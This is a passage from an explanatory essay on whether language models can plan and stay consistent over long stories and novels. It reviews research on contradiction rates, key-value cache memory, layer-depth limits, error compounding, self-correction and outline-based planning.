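A story can also have a clear arc and contradict itself along the way. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, tested this with 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They distinguished five kinds of error, which concern the timeline and plot logic, the characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and the narration. A language model, o4-mini, searched each story for conflicting passages and had to quote both. These are some of the results:

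| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 6,237 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |

The most common errors were in factual details and in timeline or plot logic. The true rates are probably higher, because o4-mini found only 55 percent of 1,000 errors that the researchers had planted in other stories. About 88 percent of the errors it reported in that test were real. If it did equally well on the models' own errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 0.84 errors per 10,000 words and GPT-5 about 0.18. Two professional novelists who looked for the planted errors found only 17 percent, so an ordinary reader would probably miss many such contradictions.

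These rates are low for models from 2025 and earlier, all of which have successors. Human authors make similar mistakes. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the second.

The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story, so the models didn't become more likely to contradict any given statement as the text grew, even though the number of pairs of statements that could conflict rises approximately with the square of the length. For the types of error whose positions the researchers averaged, the original fact usually came about a fifth of the way into the story. Contradictions about geography or dates came about 30 percent of the story's length away from the fact, or some 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. The average gap for mix-ups of narrative perspective was under 5 percent.

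Li, Guo and colleagues describe the contradictions as clustering between 40 and 60 percent of the way through. But their averages lie between 34 and 49 percent, apart from the perspective errors, which came very early. The later of two sentences picked at random from a story would on average be two-thirds of the way through, so the contradictions came earlier than chance would suggest. We would expect the opposite if the models gradually lost track of the story. The averages might also be early because o4-mini missed more errors in the later parts.

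Two small Qwen models were also less certain of the next token in the passages with errors. Their average entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 12 and 19 percent higher there than in the stories as a whole. The researchers' conclusion that the models don't err unknowingly is too strong, because factual contradictions tend to occur in names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even in a consistent story.

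Most of these errors are failures to track what has already happened. Only a few of the 19 subtypes concern the shape of the story, mainly abandoned plot elements and effects without causes. A low error rate isn't evidence that a story has an overall shape, because a model could avoid every contradiction by writing a diary of unrelated events.

### Complete novels

There is much less evidence about whole novels. In *Towards A "Novel" Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues had people evaluate long fiction in English and Chinese written by humans, by models and by both together. The models' fiction tended to start well and end badly. This could mean that the models didn't represent an ending in advance, or that they did but accumulating errors kept them from reaching it.

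*AutoFiction* is a platform with 41 books in various genres, all written by AI systems. An agent harness, a program that runs a model through the steps of a long task, produced the books. Readers can review whole books, comment on chapters and annotate paragraphs. Early readers praised some descriptions and concepts, but reported that the novels often lacked long-range coherence, repeated ideas, included distracting details and had weak dialogue. Repeated ideas are a structural problem that a search for contradictions would miss, because a chapter that repeats the previous chapter's point doesn't contradict it.

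*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built specifically to write novels. The researchers work at Pageshift Entertainment, which develops such models. They started from the base version of Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, because they think that training a model to be a helpful and honest assistant makes it explain too much and resolve conflicts too directly. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 public-domain books, each with a plan that other models had reconstructed from the text. From a single prompt, the finished model writes a plan for the book and then the chapters. It outperformed the much larger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the researchers' tests of writing quality, but they still list consistency over long texts as an unsolved problem.

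Elkins reports preliminary results from her laboratory's study of complete AI-generated novels. The same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on how the researchers accessed it, what prompts they used and how they divided the work into steps. The procedure may therefore account for much of a novel's structure, whether good or bad.

David Corn, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, gave Claude a seven-sentence premise for a novel. In it, a failed novelist secretly publishes a book written by AI, which becomes a bestseller. After the truth comes out, he writes another bestseller about the scandal. Claude produced fifteen chapters totaling only 6,000 words. When Corn asked for a full-length novel, it wrote 48,000 words in 41 chapters, and he thought the result was not so bad.

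The book rises, falls and rises again, but Corn's premise already contained that arc. Claude added a link to the plot, a daughter who suggests that the hero write about what happened, but she first appeared in the short version that Claude wrote before starting the long one. If the model could still read the short version, it had a complete story to work from. The novel could therefore have the same shape whether or not the model's activations contained anything about the ending when it wrote the first page of the long version.

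## Can a model that writes left to right hold and revise a plan?

When Claude wrote Corn's long novel, the short version may still have been in the conversation, so the plan may have been ordinary text. Some critics think a language model can keep a plan only in text. Others think a model would fail to carry out a long plan even if it had one, because its errors accumulate and it can't change earlier sentences.

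### The key-value cache as a store for plans

In a given model, the key-value cache depends only on the text so far, so it can't hold an arbitrary choice that the text doesn't determine. This fact explains the failures at Hangman, and the argument about text also starts from it.

But the cache can hold conclusions that the model has inferred from the text but that the text doesn't state. Suppose that at the end of the first scene of the clock story, the model's activations represent the father as lost, although no sentence has mentioned a death. The keys and values computed from those activations stay in the cache, and the model can attend to them in every later scene.

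*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) found that the cache can carry information that is not in the text. Huang and Liu asked Qwen3 4B for a number between 1 and 30, and it answered 17. They then increased the activation of one neuron at the last token before the answer, and removed the change before the model processed the first digit. The model again wrote "1", but followed it with "5" instead of "7". The text was identical in both runs up to that point, so the difference could only have come through the cache. Replacing some of the stored keys and values accounted for part of the effect. Replacing the output of one attention head in a later layer was enough to restore 17.

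This is a clean but very small demonstration. Huang and Liu selected the prompt because the answer switched, and on a new prompt the same kind of change affected the probabilities but left the answer at 17. The information also had to last for only one token, whereas the rhymes that Gemma 3 27B stores at a line break last for about eight tokens.

### What limits the cache

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) points out that ordinary generation only adds to the cache. If a plot turn makes an early plan useless, the model can store a new plan with the latest tokens, but the old one stays in the cache. Later tokens then have to attend to the new plan instead of the old one, much as readers have to disregard what they first learned about Mary's diet.

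A more serious limit is that attention carries information only upwards through the layers, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) explain in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. At layer 21, a token can use what earlier tokens had computed by layer 20, but nothing they computed higher up. If a plan forms in layer 40, information about it can reach the lower layers of later tokens only through the token that the model writes, which becomes part of its input. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits.

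The number of layers in a model therefore limits how many times it can revise a plan it hasn't written down. Each revision that builds on the previous one has to happen at least one layer higher, so a model with 60 layers can make at most 60 such revisions in a row, however long the novel is. Beyond that, it has to work the plan out again from the text.

This limit hardly matters for some plans. In the omens example, the model only needs to count the omens, and attention can take account of them all at once. The limit matters when each step depends on the result of the one before. Tirosh and colleagues tested this with a task like following five cups in a shell game, in which the model reads a starting order and a series of rearrangements and has to give the final order. A two-layer transformer solved sequences of up to 6 rearrangements, but got almost none right at 12, even with eight times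 the usual amount of training.

They then built a version that also receives, with each token, the probabilities that produced it. This gives the lower layers far more than 17 bits of information about what the upper layers had computed. The best version solved sequences of every length up to 16, the longest in its training, and 96 percent of sequences twice as long. Language models of up to 1 billion parameters with the same addition did better than standard models trained on the same amount of text, and at least as well as standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They improved most on procedural tasks such as arithmetic with many numbers. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a transformer whose lowest layer can read the highest-level representations of earlier tokens.

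Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on how much step-by-step work a model can do between one written token and the next. They counted the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions, in which each needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B reading T tokens, the chain has at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

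operations, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Going from a story of 1,000 tokens to a novel of 128,000 adds only about 140. In a recurrent network, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

Nobody has measured how many steps a plot requires, and 11,000 operations may be enough to decide that a father is dead. But an intricate plot could exceed the limit, because each step can depend on the one before. In Riedl and Young's planner, for example, each added action determines what the planner has to look for next. A transformer working out such a chain without writing anything down would have to fit it into its layers, but if it can write, it can use as many steps as it has tokens.

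### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that long texts are beyond these models for a different reason. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". These are the chances for three error rates:

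| Error rate per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. In September 2025 he still called autoregressive LLMs "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

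The table also shows that an error rate ten times lower allows a text ten times longer, so the result depends heavily on e. Li, Guo and colleagues counted contradictions in generated stories, which gives a rough estimate of e. GPT-5 made about 0.18 errors per 10,000 words, or about one per 74,000 tokens, after correction for missed and false reports. At that rate, a novel of 100,000 tokens would contain 1.4 contradictions on average, and about a quarter of such novels would contain none. Errors in that study also rose roughly in proportion to length, as they would at a constant rate. LeCun's formula may therefore describe contradictions fairly well, but with an error rate some 70 times lower than in the first row of the table. This conclusion and the estimate for novels extrapolate from stories of about 9,000 words.

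The assumption of independence fails more clearly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the best of the open models tested, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

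The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the more often the models got the hundredth turn wrong. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reasoned before answering. In a separate test of how many steps a model can carry out in one answer, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

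With this kind of dependence, a text that has gone wrong is likely to get worse, so a model that has muddled one character's history may go on to muddle others. But if errors cluster in some texts, then for the same average number of errors, more texts have none at all. LeCun's formula would therefore underestimate both the share of long texts that are flawless and how bad the flawed ones are.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. They divide a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which the nearby text makes easy:

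P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e₁ is the error rate on key tokens and e₂ the much lower rate on the others. They cite a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. That alone wouldn't save a novel. Nine percent of 100,000 tokens is 9,000, and with an error rate of 0.001 on each, the chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 8,000. Their optimistic conclusion requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. If a novel had only 200 decisions that could ruin its plot, the chance would be 82 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues present this slower growth as a hypothesis, and they haven't fitted their formula to data.

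The assumption that errors can't be corrected fits fiction worst. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a text can go off course and come back. Suppose that at each token, a story on course has a 0.001 chance of going off course, and a story off course has a 0.01 chance of returning. The long-run share of time on course is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 percent, and doesn't depend on the story's length. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems but reports no results.

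Models sometimes recover from a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered one step of a model's correct reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model fixed the error unprompted in 27 percent of the continuations. A storyteller can also make a mistake true, which someone solving a math problem can't do. If the model accidentally writes that the clock struck nine on a morning when it should be silent, the next paragraph can reveal that Marta secretly started it. Such repairs keep the story consistent but may ruin a plan, since the ticking in the last sentence would no longer be a surprise.

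### Text that the model cannot take back

Elkins observes that in ordinary generation, a model doesn't go back and rewrite earlier text to fit later developments unless someone adds a loop for planning or editing. Without one, a model that generates a twist in chapter 20 can use an earlier detail that happens to prepare for it, but can't add a new one to chapter 2.

Writing left to right is a handicap, but it doesn't rule out holding and revising a plan. Dickens published his novels in instalments and couldn't change the early chapters once readers had them, but he could revise his private notes as often as he liked.

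A model can use a story's ending to revise its beginning if a program has it draft, reread and rewrite the story, even though it writes each version from left to right. When the model writes the second version of chapter 2, the first version of chapter 20 is already in its input, so information about the twist can affect the setup through ordinary attention.

Rereading is the difficult part of revision, because a model has to find a problem before it can fix it. The smaller models that de Langis and colleagues tested often failed to report that a vegetarian had eaten a cheeseburger. Models may also be worse at judging their own work. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes how models reliably fix errors attributed to someone else but miss the same errors in their own output. A revision program could try presenting the draft to the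 model as another writer's.

Training models to spot errors is also difficult. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted errors in chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. This didn't significantly improve performance even on simple artificial tasks. When the models did catch their own errors, they often repeated them in the correction. The planted errors differed too much from the ones the models made themselves. Reinforcement learning has worked better because it trains a model on its own mistakes, but it requires a way to score the result, which is hard to find for fiction.

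### Models that write in another order

Another approach is to train a model that can go back and change its text. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained small transformers to output editing actions instead of finished text. At each step the model inserts a token, moves a cursor, deletes the token to the left of the cursor or stops, and a separate program applies the action. At editing existing text, these models did better overall than models of the same size trained on the same examples to rewrite the text from left to right, and they needed a third as many steps. The rewriting models were better, though, at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone.

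When the task was to continue a text, going back didn't help much. Two of the three language models used as judges favored ordinary left-to-right continuations, choosing those by Diab's models in only 16 to 31 percent of comparisons. The third chose each kind about equally often.

When a version trained to correct itself repeated a token by mistake, it deleted the repeat about 86 percent of the time, but it rarely caught a wrong token that was plausible. In fiction, the errors that matter most are plausible ones, since "her father wound the clock" is as good a sentence as "her father stopped the clock". The training may explain this weakness, since Diab generated the writing orders and the errors with a program. The training examples therefore never showed a person revising a sentence because of what came later.

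Text diffusion models don't write from left to right. They start with a passage of masked or random tokens and fill it in over many steps, using the whole passage as context at each step. In principle, a model could write the last sentence first and fit the others to it. In many of these models, however, a token can't change once it has been filled in, so they still can't revise what they have written.

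Diab compared the cursor models with two families of diffusion models of similar size, using continuations cut to the same length. A judge preferred the cursor models in 62 to 74 percent of cases. The diffusion models' texts had a perplexity of 99 to 145 under GPT-2, compared with about 13 for texts from Diab's left-to-right models. That measure may favor left-to-right writing, since GPT-2 is a left-to-right model, but the judge's preferences also went against the diffusion models. The diffusion models made 128 passes over each text. The models all had fewer than 400 million parameters and the texts were at most 220 tokens, less than a page, so we can't tell from these results whether a large diffusion model would plan a long story better.

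LeCun proposes predicting something more abstract than words. In his design, higher levels predict further ahead and in less detail, and each sets goals for the level below. His example is a trip from an office in New York to Paris. The top level sets the goal of getting to the airport, the next selects a taxi or a train, and the lowest plans the walk down to the street. A model could write a novel in a similar way, with one level determining the father's fate, another arranging the scenes and a third writing the sentences.

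The small model in *CHAPTERBREAK* gives some support to this idea. It predicted a vector for each coming segment, and it recognized the next chapter's opening more often than far larger word-by-word models did. But it only had to choose among openings that people had written. To write a novel, such a model would also have to turn each predicted vector into good sentences, and a vector close to the right one may correspond to a chapter that makes no sense.

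### Outlines and plans for the next chapter

The simplest way to separate a plan from its wording is to have an ordinary model write an outline first. The systems Re3 (2022) and DOC (2023) had language models write a setting, characters and an outline, then gave these back to the models as they wrote the story. People designed these steps. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, story generation still relies almost entirely on prompts and has no established training method.

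*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) describes a method for planning a story's next chapter, developed using 30 books published in 2024 or later. For each chapter, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasoned about this material and wrote a more detailed plan, which an untrained copy of the same model used to write the chapter.

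To score a plan, they measured how much it helped the untrained copy predict the chapter that the human author had really written. If x is the story material, a the plan and y the real chapter, the improvement in percent is

I = 100 × [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)]

where PPL is perplexity. A plan earned the full reward if it lowered perplexity by at least 2 percent, and nothing if it lowered it by less than 0.05 percent. Before training, the plans made the real chapter very slightly harder to predict. After training, they lowered its perplexity by 0.6 to 1.7 percent on average, depending on the genre.

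This reward avoids one weakness of teacher forcing. The human chapter is still fixed, but the model chooses its own plan and is rewarded for how well that plan prepares for thousands of tokens of text. However, an excellent plan that differs from the author's would earn nothing.

People who worked in creative writing then compared chapters from the test books. These are the estimated probabilities that they would prefer a chapter written from a trained plan:

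| Quality | Compared with no plan | Compared with an untrained plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% |
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% |

Compared with having no plan, the trained plans improved the chapters' creativity and language but barely improved their plot. If the plans mainly supplied better events, we would expect the plot to improve most. But the synopsis had already given every version the main events, so there may have been little left to improve. Each comparison also rests on only 20 judgments, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the human author's chapter to any of the model's.

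More importantly for planning, the sketch of the whole story came from summaries of the finished book. The model therefore only had to decide how to fill in one chapter of someone else's plot, not invent an ending or decide how to reach it. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) takes up the same task with reasoning in vectors instead of words, which would make the reasoning unreadable again.

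### Does a written outline refute the local view?

All of these results are consistent with the view that models learn only which passages follow which. On that view, the outline holds the plan that the model can't hold in its activations. If the outline includes the discovery of the father's body in chapter 12, the model can write that chapter by expanding a sentence in its input. The outline also brings the beginning and end of the story closer together. The opening and last chapter of a novel may be 100,000 tokens apart, but in an outline they're a few hundred apart, well within the range where models are reliable.

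*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that erasing the written reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on two sets of math problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. The models needed the text, as models did in Hangman. If plotting a novel takes comparable work, a model that writes one without a draft may not have a worked-out plot anywhere.

The opposing answer is that someone still has to write the outline and follow it. If the model writes it, the model has to choose an early event that makes a later one possible, which is the problem of the whole story on a smaller scale. A model can use templates to solve that problem for familiar plots, but not easily when the prompt combines conditions that no template covers, as in the planning problems where Wang and Kreminski found that reasoning models did best.

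Models can also fail to follow the outline. Sinha and colleagues' models failed at long sums although they received every step of the plan, and GPT-4 often didn't follow the arc that its instructions specified. To follow an outline, a model has to connect the sentence it is writing with a line that may be 50,000 tokens back, which takes more than knowing what tends to follow the last few sentences. Preparing for the ending in the early chapters is harder still, because the model must use the outline's last line while writing scenes that the line doesn't mention.

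The second answer is the stronger reply to the claim that these models can only chain neighboring passages together, though it doesn't show that a model represents an ending that nobody has written down. It also makes shaping easy to test, because researchers can change a written ending without touching any activations. They could give a model an outline of the clock story and change only the last line, so that the father comes home instead of being dead. Then they could compare many versions of the first scene written from each outline. If the model wrote the father's order differently depending on the ending, and readers of the whole story thought the matching opening prepared for the ending better, the model would be shaping its opening towards an ending it represents. If the first scenes were the same, the model would be following the outline as a list of instructions, one at a time.
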